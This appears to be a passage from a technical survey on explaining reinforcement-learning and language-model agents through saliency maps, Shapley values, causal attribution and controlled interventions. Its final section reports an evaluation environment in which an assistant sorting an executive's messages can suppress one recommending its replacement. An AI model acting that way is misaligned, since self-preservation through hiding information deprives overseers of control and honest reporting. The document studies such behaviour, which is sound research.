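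Running the original agent on masked input gives more direct evidence. Shi and colleagues found that the agent's return was at least as high as with the full picture. In 2020, they had found a similar result for the simulated car, whose return was higher with masked input on nine of ten maps. They conclude that the masks remove only irrelevant background.

The higher returns also suggest that the hidden background was affecting some of the agent's actions, usually for the worse, as in the billboard problem. If the masks had left every action unchanged, the returns would have differed only by chance. The bound would keep a distraction visible if training enforced it exactly, but training also rewards the mask network for hiding pixels, so the network may hide a feature that changes the actions only slightly or occasionally. A good return is therefore a poor test of whether the hidden pixels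 had any influence.

### Hiding one frame at a time

In another experiment, Shi and colleagues intervened on the agent's recent history without a learned mask. They blacked out part of the picture in one or more of the four frames, numbered from 1 (the oldest) to 4 (the current one), and measured the unchanged agent's return.

When Shi and colleagues hid the region in frame 1, 2 or 3 alone, the return did not obviously change. Hiding it in frame 4, the current frame, lowered the return more. The return fell further when they hid the region in frames 3 and 4 together, and the agent came close to collapse when they hid it in frames 2 to 4 or in all four. Hiding it in frames 1 to 3 did not cause a collapse, because the agent could still see the current frame. They conclude that older frames matter less to the current decision.

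Hiding frame 3 alone seemed to make no difference, but hiding frames 3 and 4 together was clearly worse than hiding frame 4 alone. Frame 3's influence therefore depends on what else the agent can see. Successive frames are largely redundant, so an analyst who tested them one at a time would underestimate the agent's use of the past.

Return is also an indirect measure of influence, since an agent can change many actions without scoring less. Some of the collapse may have occurred because the blacked-out frames were unlike those the agent was trained on. Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse to the loss of information about change over time, citing as evidence that the agent played well when their learned masks removed the background. But those masks removed different pixels and had been trained not to disturb the agent.

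Shi and colleagues then trained a new mask network for each pattern of hidden frames. With frame 3 or 4 hidden, the new masks showed more of the older frames, which they interpret as the agent shifting its attention. The agent's policy hadn't changed, so this supports the idea that it can use older frames when a newer one is missing.

### Later masks and the problem of trusting them

*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2024) introduced VisionMask, which produces a separate mask for each action the agent could take. The paper describes it as model-agnostic because, once trained, it needs only the agent's input and action. But training passes gradients through the fixed agent, as in the earlier work.

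VisionMask also requires that the agent have no preference among its actions when it sees only what the mask would normally hide, which could help with redundancy. If an agent acts on either signal, a mask that showed the lamp but not the buzzer would fail this test, because the agent would still choose confidently from the buzzer alone. The test works only if the agent becomes undecided when both signals are missing. If it always goes straight ahead on a blank screen, every mask would fail.

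In Enduro, the agent chose the same action from VisionMask's masked picture as from the full picture in 98.7% of cases, compared with 27.9% for SARFA. This measures whether the visible pixels are sufficient for the action, and VisionMask learns to make them sufficient. VisionMask had almost no advantage when Zuo and colleagues tested whether removing important pixels changes the action. They removed pixels in order of importance and averaged the probability of the original action along the way, so a lower value is better. VisionMask scored 32.9% and SARFA 33.3%.

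The choice of replacement also affected the results. In Super Mario Bros., Zuo and colleagues tried replacing hidden pixels with background, black, the average colour or a blurred picture. They also measured the probability of the original action while restoring pixels in order of importance, where higher is better. Background scored 67.5% on this restoration measure and black scored 51.7%. On the removal measure, where lower is better, black scored 16.8% and background 20.4%. No replacement was best on every measure, and the researchers chose background for its balance across them.

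Another weakness of learned masks is that the network producing the mask receives the whole picture, including the parts it hides. Suppose it detects an oncoming car and learns that a particular patch of road makes the agent swerve. It could hide the car and show only the patch, and the agent would still swerve. The loss of Shi and colleagues does not rule this out, and its sparsity term would favour it if the patch were smaller than the car. An analyst can check for this by changing the supposed cause directly. In one example, Zuo and colleagues removed a carnivorous plant that their mask had highlighted, and Mario jumped right instead of moving left.

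Other researchers train a mask together with the agent to make the agent ignore distractions. *MaDi* (2023) does this using only the game's reward, without labels for the relevant pixels. Such a mask is part of the agent, but a hidden pixel can still influence an action by changing which other pixels the mask shows.

In *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) object that a mask network is an ordinary neural network, and nobody knows how it will behave in situations it hasn't seen. They instead place masks inside the agent, on the connections through which it combines information from different parts of the picture. In the first layer, each mask value depends on only two parts of the picture, and a training penalty limits the number of open connections. On the Procgen games, where agents train on 200 levels and then face new ones,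 their agents generalised significantly better than agents with ordinary input masks. However, the method depends on the agent's architecture, since it works only for agents built this way.

The objection also applies to masks trained afterwards to explain a finished agent. In Shi and colleagues' 2020 experiment, a simulated car that had learned to drive on a plain map got stuck at a corner surrounded by grass and a lake. The mask had moved from the white edge line to the grass and water, and they concluded that the agent's attention had shifted. But the training map had no such corner, so the mask network may also have failed on the unfamiliar input. Repainting the lake and driving the car through the same corner again would help distinguish the two explanations.

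## Removing parts of the input: saliency maps, Shapley values and their tests

An analyst can disturb one part of an image at a time and measure how much the agent's output changes, instead of training a network to find the pixels that matter. Colouring each part of the image by the size of that change gives a saliency map. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) applies this method to agents that see the current frame of a game as a greyscale image of 80 by 80 pixels and carry a memory of earlier frames. Each agent has an actor, which outputs the probability of each action, and a critic, which outputs an estimate of future reward.

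The procedure for one location in the picture has four steps:

1. Make a blurred copy of the current frame.
2. Mix the copy into the original, so that the blur is strongest at the chosen location and fades out over several pixels.
3. Give the agent the mixed frame in place of the current one, leaving all earlier frames as they were.
4. Compare the agent's output with its output for the original frame.

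The score for the actor is

S = ½ Σ (uₐ − u′ₐ)²

where uₐ is the number that the network computes for action a before it converts these numbers into probabilities, u′ₐ is the same number for the blurred frame, and the sum runs over the actions. The critic's score is half the squared change in its estimate. Greydanus and colleagues scored every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 altered frames for each frame of play.

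"Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents" removes information by blurring part of the screen, because a grey square would add edges and a colour of its own. Blurring the ball in Pong makes its position less certain without putting a new object on the screen. The paper measures changes in the logits, the network's outputs before they are converted to probabilities, because these gave sharper maps than the probabilities did. However, adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the map can highlight a region that doesn't affect the agent's choice.

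The best evidence for the method comes from a test with a planted cue. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to copy an expert in three games. Some agents saw the expert's most probable action encoded in a few pixels at the top of the screen, while control agents saw random values there. All the agents scored at least as well as humans, and the researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games. When 31 students compared the two kinds of agent in Breakout, the share who judged the control agent's strategy more robust rose from 35.5% without the maps to 58.1% with them. Because the planted pixels contained the whole answer in one small place, the test shows that the maps can reveal a strong, compact cue, but not how well they reveal weaker or scattered ones.

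The maps are harder to interpret when the agent has a memory. One agent beat its computer opponent in Pong more than 95% of the time. While it was lining up its winning shot, the map highlighted its own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting the predictable movements of the ball and the opponent. But they had blurred only the current frame. The agent could have known the ball's position and speed from earlier frames, in which case the ball still influenced the shot. Blurring the ball in every frame would have shown whether the agent was ignoring it or remembering it.

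### Effects on the chosen action

A feature can change an agent's output without having much to do with the action it chose. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a chess position where the program Stockfish moves a white bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's own queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it lowers the value of every move, so earlier methods highlight it.

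Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), uses Q-values, which are the agent's estimates of the return from each action. It converts them into shares:

P(a) = exp Q(a) / Σ exp Q(b)

The analyst removes a feature and calculates Δp, the fall in the chosen action's share. If the removal lowers all Q-values equally, Δp is zero. The analyst then recalculates the shares among the other actions alone and measures how far the removal has shifted them, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D. With K = 1/(1 + D), the score is the harmonic mean of K and Δp:

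S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The score is low if the chosen action's share barely falls or if the removal mainly rearranges the alternatives.

Suppose a maze agent assigns a value of 2 to going left and 1 each to going right and going straight, so it goes left. The table shows what happens when an analyst removes one of three features.

| Feature removed | New values (left, right, straight) | Δp | SARFA score | New choice |
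|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reward that every route reaches | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | left |
| Cheese in the left corridor | 0, 1, 1 | 0.42 | 0.59 | right or straight |
| A closed door in the right corridor | 2, 4, 1 | 0.46 | 0.55 | right |

SARFA correctly gives no credit to the reward that every route reaches, but its score for the door is more doubtful. The agent went left because the door was closed, and removing the door lowers the share of "left" more than removing the cheese does. The door still scores lower than the cheese because removing it changes the value of an alternative. Puri and colleagues intend this, since they want a map to show what makes the chosen move good. Δp without the correction is a better measure of what the agent's choice depends on.

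"Explain Your Move", the paper that introduced SARFA, tested saliency maps on 40 chess players, who each tried 15 puzzles. The players solved 56.7% of the puzzles without a map, 72.4% with SARFA, 40.8% with the method of Greydanus and colleagues, and 24.6% with a method that uses only the change in the chosen move's value. In a second test, three experts marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and SARFA's scores matched their marks well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.92. Both tests measure how well a map shows which pieces matter to the winning move, so a map could do well even if the program found the move in some other way.

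SARFA needs no gradients, so it works on Stockfish, but it needs the value of every action, which many agents don't provide. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that removing pieces can't show how important an empty square is, and that removing them one at a time ignores dependencies between them.

### From bright regions to claims about the agent

People usually go beyond describing which regions of a saliency map are bright and use the map to explain the agent's behaviour. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, for example that it was aiming at something, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

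Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of this kind using Toybox, a version of the Atari games in which a researcher can set the position of every object. The game draws the altered picture itself, so the picture follows the game's drawing rules, which a blurred patch does not.

| Claim | Intervention | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| In Breakout, the agent aims at a tunnel through the bricks | Shift or mirror the bricks, in some trials with the ball and paddle | The tunnel's saliency depended on where it was |
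| In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the agent uses the displayed score to find its way | Freeze the score, count it down, randomise it or reset it now and then | Reward fell by different amounts, but the score's saliency hardly changed |
| In Amidar, the agent looks out for enemies that are close | Move enemies nearer or farther away | Saliency did not change detectably |

The experiment with the displayed score is the most informative because it measured the agent's performance as well as the saliency map. Tampering with the score reduced the agent's reward, which confirms that the score influenced the agent, as the map indicated. But the score was about equally bright on the map whether the reward fell slightly or sharply. Across the interventions, the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27.

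The other two experiments measured the saliency map itself. They refute the idea that brightness follows the tunnel or the distance to an enemy, but they don't establish what the agent responds to. If brightness is an unreliable sign of influence, steady brightness can't show that the agent ignores nearby enemies. Testing that would require moving an enemy closer and seeing whether the agent turns away.

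Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. Shi and colleagues, who developed the learned masks for Atari agents, called this conclusion contentious. They wrote that the test does not work for recurrent agents, which carry a memory from step to step, and that it checks whether maps match human inspection, when a map is supposed to show the regions the model relies on.

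An agent's memory limits the test less than Atrey and colleagues suggest. They studied agents without recurrent memory and warned that repeated interventions would work badly on recurrent ones, which might remember earlier changes, though they expected other parts of the method to carry over. An analyst can avoid the problem by replaying the recorded history up to a chosen frame, which restores the agent's memory, and then making a single change.

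The objection about human judgement is partly right. "Tunnel" is a human concept, and if the agent had learned to respond only to a gap on one side of the wall, a map that dimmed when the gap moved would describe the agent correctly. But the claims in the surveyed papers were in human terms, and such a claim is false if the agent doesn't respond to the thing named in it. The objection is therefore a defence of the maps but not of the explanations that people drew from them. It also doesn't apply to the experiment with the displayed score, because the loss of reward there didn't depend on anyone's opinion of what should matter.

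*CausalAgents* (2022), a benchmark for programs that forecast traffic movement, relies more on human judgement. People labelled which road users influenced the driver in recorded scenes, and the benchmark deletes road users they judged irrelevant. A robust forecaster should make nearly the same forecast after the deletion. If the forecast changes a lot, the forecaster may be relying on a coincidental pattern or reacting to an unusually empty road, or the people may have overlooked a real influence. The benchmark tests how the forecaster depends on other road users, but it relies on the labels for how the driver depends on them, because the recorded driver never faces the emptier road.

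### Actions, returns and estimates

If an agent would act on either of two signals in different regions, blurring one region at a time detects neither. Shapley values avoid this by averaging each feature's effect over sets of the other features. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) argued that earlier applications of Shapley values to reinforcement learning were incorrect or incomplete and had overlooked the agent's performance. Their extended account, *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), distinguishes a feature's influence on the agent's behaviour, on the outcome of that behaviour, and on a prediction of the outcome.

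Their example is a car that follows road signs, each of which gives the direction and distance to its destination. At the first junction the sign points right, but the road to the left is equally long. To see all three kinds of influence, suppose a wrong turn at a second junction adds six miles, and the car turns at random if it can't see the direction. An observer forecasts the length of the trip from the signs, assuming the car will follow them.

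| Information hidden | Probability of the turn shown on the sign | Expected length of the trip | Observer's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction at the first junction | falls from 1 to 0.5 | unchanged | unchanged |
| Direction at the second junction | falls from 1 to 0.5 | rises by 3 miles | unchanged |
| Distance at either junction | unchanged | unchanged | less accurate |

In the first two columns of results, the car loses the information, while in the last column only the observer does. Confusing them leads to errors. For example, the critic in an Atari agent guides training but does not choose actions during play, so its saliency map shows what affects an estimate of reward rather than the agent's actions. Similarly, measuring an agent's score with part of the screen hidden shows the effect on outcomes, not behaviour.

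To calculate Shapley values for behaviour, the analyst has to specify how the agent acts when some features are missing. Beechey and colleagues average the agent's action probabilities over all the situations that share the known feature values, weighted by how often the agent encounters them. They prove that no other policy that uses only the known features comes closer to the original in mean squared error. They decided against training a new agent on the remaining features, since it might act differently from the original, and against replacing missing features with a special "unknown" value, since the agent was never trained to interpret one.

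That proof shows that the averaged policy gives the best forecast of the agent's action from partial information. The averaging draws the removed features conditional on the known ones, so it measures how well features predict the action and can give credit to a buzzer that the agent ignores. The framework also allows the removed features to be drawn independently of the known ones.

The road-sign example shows how much the scores depend on this choice. Two cars both turn right when they see the whole sign. When they see only the distance, car A turns at random and car B still turns right. The direction then scores 0.5 and the distance 0 for car A, while each scores 0.25 for car B. An analyst could not work out which scores are correct from any log of trips with complete signs.

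Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because the number of feature sets doubles with each additional feature and passes a million at twenty features. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces this computation by training a network to estimate the scores for any state, so the analyst doesn't have to start again at each one. The network can be trained on noisy estimates from single samples, which removes the need for a separate model of how the agent acts when features are missing. The method can also use data recorded under a different policy and update its estimates while the agent is still learning.

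### Features that cause other features

A change in the world usually affects more than one feature. If a field becomes more humid, the crop may also grow faster, so an irrigation program that reads both humidity and crop weight will receive two new values. *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) measures the combined effect of such changes on the agent's action.

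Their method needs a causal graph with arrows between features within a step, from features to the action, and from one step to the next. The analyst must know these arrows in advance or infer them with a separate algorithm. The method then uses recorded trajectories to fit an equation for each variable, assuming that the variable is a function of its direct causes plus noise. To explain the action at one moment, the analyst

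1. works out how much noise each variable contained at that moment,
2. changes one feature by a small amount δ and keeps the noise the same,
3. recalculates every feature that depends on it, and then the action, and
4. divides the size of the change in the action by δ.

Keeping the noise makes this a question about what would have happened in that particular case. A saliency method instead changes one input and leaves the others unchanged.

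In the irrigation example, humidity affects the action both directly and indirectly, through crop weight. Wang and colleagues report that including the indirect effect raises the importance of humidity. But the equations in their appendix imply that, in the case they show, the indirect effect is less than 5% as strong as the direct one if the previous day's irrigation was between 0 and 1. Any large difference between the scores with and without the indirect effect would therefore have to come from errors in the fitted equations, which they acknowledge can bias the result.

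A second example shows more clearly how the two kinds of score differ. A car must reach an end point quickly and stop there. Its program receives the speed, the distance from the start and the distance to the end, but uses only the distance to the end to decide when to brake. A saliency method gives the distance from the start a score of zero. The causal method gives both distances the same peak score, about 0.50, around the moment when the car switches to braking, because a car farther from the start is closer to the end.

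Both scores are correct, but for different interventions. Editing the distance travelled in the program's input would not affect when the car brakes, but moving the car forward along the road would. The causal score depends on the graph, which has an arrow from the distance travelled to the distance remaining. Moving the end point instead would change the distance remaining but not the distance travelled. If the arrow were reversed, the distance travelled would score zero. The analyst therefore has to decide which physical change the graph should represent.

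To measure the influence of earlier states, Wang and colleagues join copies of the graph, one for each step. They applied this to a simplified game of blackjack, in which the agent repeatedly decides whether to draw another card. The value of the hand had about the same importance for the final decision at whichever step they changed it, because a point added early still counts in the final total. Earlier actions mattered less the further back they were. The agent doesn't need a memory for this, because the early hand influences the late decision through the cards on the table. Hiding the early hand from a record of the game would have no effect on the agent.

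Changing a blackjack hand by one point seldom changes the decision, so the hand's importance for the action was zero at most steps. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured changes in the Q-value, but they recommend this only as a supplement, because a feature can affect the Q-value without affecting the action. In the irrigation problem, for example, pests affect the expected yield but not how much the program waters.

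The method works best with a few named quantities. Wang and colleagues note that their models may work poorly on images, which have many features that interact in complicated ways. Fitting the agent's own equation from logs also brings back the problem of signals that always agree. An analyst who can query the agent could avoid this by using the agent itself in place of that equation and fitting equations only for the world.

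### What a score can't reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large class of methods, we cannot conclude from a positive score that increasing the feature would increase the output, or from a score of zero that changing the feature would make no difference.

The theorems cover methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its feature scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over a baseline, a set of comparison inputs. This is the efficiency axiom of the Shapley value, measured from the baseline average. A method is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of functions that each use one feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along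 a path from the baseline to the input.

Suppose a driving program sets its braking force using only the gap to the car in front. At the present gap of 20 metres the force is 0.5, and its average over the baseline is 0.3. Because the gap is the only feature, completeness fixes its score at 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. A program that brakes harder at 18 metres than at 20 gets the same score as one that brakes more gently at 18, as long as both have a force of 0.5 at 20 metres and an average of 0.3. If the average were 0.5, the score would be zero, however strongly the program responded to small changes in the gap.

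The main theorem generalises this. An analyst has two rival hypotheses about how the output behaves when one feature moves a little from its present value, and uses the scores to choose between them. Let the specificity be the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and the sensitivity the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, both for the least favourable model. Then

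specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Random guessing does equally well. The proof keeps the model's behaviour fixed near the current input and changes it elsewhere until the score takes any desired value. This requires a baseline that includes inputs outside that neighbourhood, and a family of models flexible enough to contain the changed versions. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough.

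The theorem assumes continuous features, though Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to discrete ones with more than a few values. Shapley values can mislead in the same way for on-off cues. Suppose an agent sees two independent cues, each on half the time. It chooses action 1 with probability 1/3 if both are on, 0 if only one is on, and 1 if neither is. When both are on, each cue has a Shapley value of zero under independent draws, yet switching either one off lowers the probability from 1/3 to 0.

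The theorem covers the worst case, and the scores might still work well for the models people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used the scores to judge whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output more, and whether small changes to the feature affected the output at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was about as good as chance. The networks weren't agents, but a policy is also a function from inputs to outputs, and the theorem doesn't depend on what the output is used for.

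Under independent draws, a nonzero Shapley value still shows that the model uses the feature somewhere in the range of inputs that the calculation covers. It doesn't show whether the model uses the feature near the present input, or in which direction. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. Scoring a lamp and a buzzer as a group would avoid dividing the credit arbitrarily, but it wouldn't show which of them the agent follows.

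Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the what-if question precisely and then querying the model. To find out whether the driving program brakes harder at 18 metres, an analyst can enter 18 metres and check the output. The theorem limits what someone can infer from the scores, so it doesn't apply when the analyst observes the relevant output directly. The researchers used such queries to get the correct answers for their experiments. For each feature, they made 20 copies of an input, moved the feature by up to a tenth of its range in either direction, and recorded the outputs.

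For an agent with a random policy, 100 repetitions at each of 20 values take 2,000 queries. The results apply only to the values tested, with the other features set as they were during the test. Testing 20 gaps between 18 and 22 metres can miss a narrow range in which the program behaves differently, and it doesn't show what the program does at five metres or when the brake lights ahead are off.

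## Controlled experiments: changing the agent's situation and running it again

Déletang and colleagues ran controlled experiments in small simulated grid worlds where agents collect pills and keys. They trained the agents themselves but analysed them using only a simulator and the agents' behaviour.

### A pill on grass or sand

In one of these worlds, the agent walks up a T-shaped maze and takes the left or right arm, one of which contains a reward pill. The researchers trained agent A only on mazes where the floor was sand when the pill was on the left and grass when it was on the right. They trained agent B on all four combinations of floor and pill location.

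In matching mazes, both agents nearly always reach the pill. To find out what guided them, the researchers picked a matching maze at random, then randomly decided whether to move the pill to the other arm without changing the floor.

| Probability | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left when the pill happens to be on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Goes right when the pill happens to be on the right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
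| Goes left when the researchers set the pill to the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Goes right when the researchers set the pill to the right | 0.473 | 0.996 |

Moving the pill from right to left raises agent A's probability of going left by only 0.009, from 0.527 to 0.536. For agent B the increase is 0.992. When the researchers randomised the floor instead, it changed the probability of going left by 0.983 for agent A and 0.012 for agent B. (In the published results agent A goes left on grass, which contradicts the description of its training, so one set of labels is probably reversed. The effect is equally large either way.)

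The difference between the first and third rows of the table comes from the weights given to the two floors. Let T be the arm the agent takes, R the pill's location and F the floor. Then

P(T = left | R = left) = Σ P(T = left | F = f, R = left) P(F = f | R = left)

P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ P(T = left | F = f, R = left) P(F = f)

where both sums run over the two floors f. The second equation is the adjustment formula, the same calculation that gave the number of wet days under the mayor's order to carry umbrellas. In the log, a pill on the left always comes with sand, so the first equation gives sand all the weight. Moving the pill doesn't change the floor, so the second gives each floor its overall share, about half. Agent A goes left on sand and almost never on grass, which gives a result near one half. The formula is valid here because whatever makes pill and floor match can affect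 the agent's choice only through the pill and the floor.

An analyst with only the log couldn't use the formula, which requires the probability that the agent goes left when the pill is on the left and the floor is grass. The log has no such run, so it lacks the necessary overlap. Déletang and colleagues estimate a probability from s successes in n runs as (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is 0.5 when there are no runs. With that value, the formula would give about 0.75 for both agents, although one ignores the pill and the other follows it. The random switches supply the missing combinations. They also make the pill's location independent of the floor, so the analyst can skip the formula and count how often the agent goes left when the pill is on the left.

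The experiment shows that agent A isn't following the pill, but someone still had to think of the floor as a possible confounder. Déletang and colleagues note that finding the confounder can be much harder than showing that one exists.

### Pushing an agent to the opposite wall

Another maze tests where an agent keeps information. The agent starts on a grass or sand tile, walks along a wide corridor, and then has to turn left if the tile was grass or right if it was sand. It sees only one tile in each direction, so it can no longer see the starting tile when it turns. Only one of the two agents tested had a memory layer, yet both reached the correct end in at least 97% of undisturbed runs.

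The agent without memory used its position as a memory, walking along the left wall after grass and the right wall after sand, then turning according to the wall beside it. The agent with a memory layer took the same routes, so the difference doesn't appear in the logs.

Near the end of the corridor, the researchers pushed each agent to the opposite wall. The agent with a memory layer still reached the correct end with a probability of 0.996 after either cue. For the other agent, the probability fell to 0.107 after grass and 0.004 after sand. Values this close to zero show that it turned according to its new position, whereas a fall to one half could have meant that the push merely confused it. For this agent, the cue affected the turn only through the agent's position, which was the mediator, and the push broke that path.

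### Working out which agent leads

In a third world, a red and a blue agent stand in a corridor and step left or right at the same moment. One of them, the leader, chooses at random, and the other usually copies it. In the log they mostly move together, which is equally likely whichever one leads. If the analyst starts with a probability of 0.5 that blue leads, it stays at 0.5 however much behaviour is logged.

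The researchers therefore pushed red to the left and watched blue. If blue leads, the push doesn't affect it, and it goes left with probability 0.5. If red leads, blue copies the step with some probability m. Bayes' rule then gives

P(blue leads | red pushed left, blue goes left) = 0.5 / (0.5 + m)

P(blue leads | red pushed left, blue goes right) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 1 − m)

The reported probabilities, 0.361 and 0.823, both correspond to a matching rate m of about 0.89, which fits an imitator that goes the wrong way about one time in ten. Déletang and colleagues describe the imitator as taking a random action 10% of the time, but if that action were equally likely to be left or right, m would be 0.95 and the probabilities would be 0.345 and 0.909.

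One match is weak evidence that red leads, because an independent blue agent would match half the time anyway. Five matches in a row would raise the odds to about 18 to 1. But the calculation assumes that one of the two agents leads. If both were following a hidden signal, pushing red wouldn't affect blue, and the analyst would conclude that blue leads. The analyst could catch this mistake by pushing blue as well, because red wouldn't respond either.

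### Unavailable agents and indirect effects

Sometimes the analyst can't run the agent again. Déletang and colleagues imagine a single recording of an unknown agent that picks up a red pill when one of two gates is open, and ask what it would have picked up if the other gate had been open. They trained one agent to prefer red pills and another to prefer green ones, assumed that the unknown agent was one of these two types, and calculated a probability of 0.992 that it would still have chosen red. The answer depends on that assumption, which nobody can test without access to the agent.

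In their final case, they trace an influence through an intermediate action. A reward lies behind a door that may be closed, and the room contains a key. Agent A almost always takes the key if the door is closed and about half the time if it is open, while agent B nearly always takes it in both situations. In agent A's undisturbed runs, success is about as common without the key as with it, because the agent rarely leaves the key behind when the door is closed. Stopping agent A from taking the key lowers its success rate from 0.98 to 0.50.

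The researchers combined the door's effect on taking the key with the key's effect on success. Through this path, closing the door had an effect on success of 0.234 for agent A and 0.001 for agent B. However, agent A's actual success rate is 0.960 with the door closed and 0.995 with it open. The 0.234 isn't an observable change, because the calculation averages the key's effect over open and closed doors.

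Déletang and colleagues say that inventing hypotheses and experiments takes ingenuity and much labour. *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (Verma and Srivastava, 2021) automates part of this work for agents in deterministic, fully observable settings. Its program has an agent carry out sequences of instructions in a simulator, and infers when each action is possible and what it changes. For example, if a delivery robot has only ever met blue crates, someone reading its log might conclude that it can't deliver others, and the program can test this. However, the program learns what the agent can do, but not what it would choose to do.

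### Language models in a mock shop

Language-model agents suit controlled experiments because a program can produce thousands of versions of the text or web page they receive. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop and asked models to choose one of eight products, shown in two rows of four. They generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories, shuffling the products, randomly assigning labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick", and varying the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews.

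They analysed the choices with a conditional logit model, which gives each product j a utility Uⱼ and a probability of being chosen:

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σ exp(Uₖ)

The sum runs over the eight products. Each product's utility is a constant plus contributions from its position, labels, price, rating and reviews. A label with coefficient β multiplies the odds of choosing the product by exp(β). For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label had a coefficient of 1.06, so it multiplied the odds by 2.9.

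The table shows what happens to a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The last row follows from the published coefficients.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Move from bottom to top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |

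All three models preferred the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle columns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth. If the researchers had always shown a product in the same place, they couldn't have separated its appeal from the effect of its position. Position still mattered when they replaced the page with a text-only list, so the effect didn't come only from how the models read images. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference.

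The results apply only to the model versions tested. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. An analyst who wants to predict a current agent's choices has to repeat the experiment on that agent.

### Averages that conceal differences

Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, ran a similar experiment on twelve models, including some from 2026. Each model chose one of five invented hotels 3,024 times. The researchers independently randomised seven attributes of each hotel and shuffled the order of the list. They reported each attribute's average marginal component effect, which *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines as the change in the probability of choosing an option when one attribute changes, averaged over the other attributes. For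 a change from level ℓ₀ to ℓ, this is

Σ π(a) [P(chosen | do(ℓ, a)) − P(chosen | do(ℓ₀, a))]

where a is a setting of the other attributes and π(a) is how often the experiment uses it.

With five hotels, the average hotel has a 20% chance of being chosen. Raising the guest rating from 3.9 to 4.7 added 31.6 percentage points to a hotel's chance, and raising the price from $129 to $249 a night subtracted 30.0. An eco-certificate added 11.6 points. A line saying that management responds to reviews added 0.1 points, and a further test ruled out an effect of 1.5 points or more in either direction.

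These figures are averages over the models as well as over the hotels' other attributes. The eco-certificate's effect ranged from 0.2 to 29.9 points across individual models. Being first in the list rather than later added about 2.9 points on average, but about 26 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. If all twelve models count equally, this one model accounts for roughly three quarters of the average effect, and the advantage averages less than one point across the other eleven.

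Effects in opposite directions can even cancel out when results from different models are pooled. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) studied when language models do things that people would disapprove of. Adding irrelevant material to the situation made such behavior more common in Anthropic's models and less common in Meta's, and had almost no effect on Google's. An analyst who pooled all the models could conclude that irrelevant material hardly matters.

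Averaging over situations causes the same problem for a single agent. Déletang and colleagues trained an agent to collect a reward that was always in the south of a room. In its usual situations, the agent collected the reward with probability 0.965. When the researchers placed the reward themselves, the probability was 0.986 in the south and 0.230 in the north.

Repeating a prompt and creating a new situation provide different information. Baig and colleagues showed most models each of 108 sets of hotels five times. The small model Phi-3-mini made its most common choice 81% of the time, so repetition was needed to estimate its probabilities. The commercial models in this test made the same choice every time, so more repetitions would have added nothing, but new combinations of hotels would still have been informative.

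### Twelve factors at once

Järviniemi and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, built eleven environments in which a model could act against people's intentions. In one, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages can suppress a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant. The researchers varied twelve factors independently, including whether the model had been given a goal, whether people's plans conflicted with that goal, whether the model faced replacement, and what the date was.

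Twelve factors with between two and eight values each allow more than seven million combinations. The researchers sampled combinations at random, collecting 628,653 runs from 23 models, and fitted a logistic regression:

log odds of the behaviour = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Here b is a baseline for each model and environment, and cᵢ(Fᵢ) is the contribution of the value that factor i takes. They preferred odds to percentage points because much of the behaviour was rare. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four points, but the first is a fivefold increase in how often the behaviour occurs.

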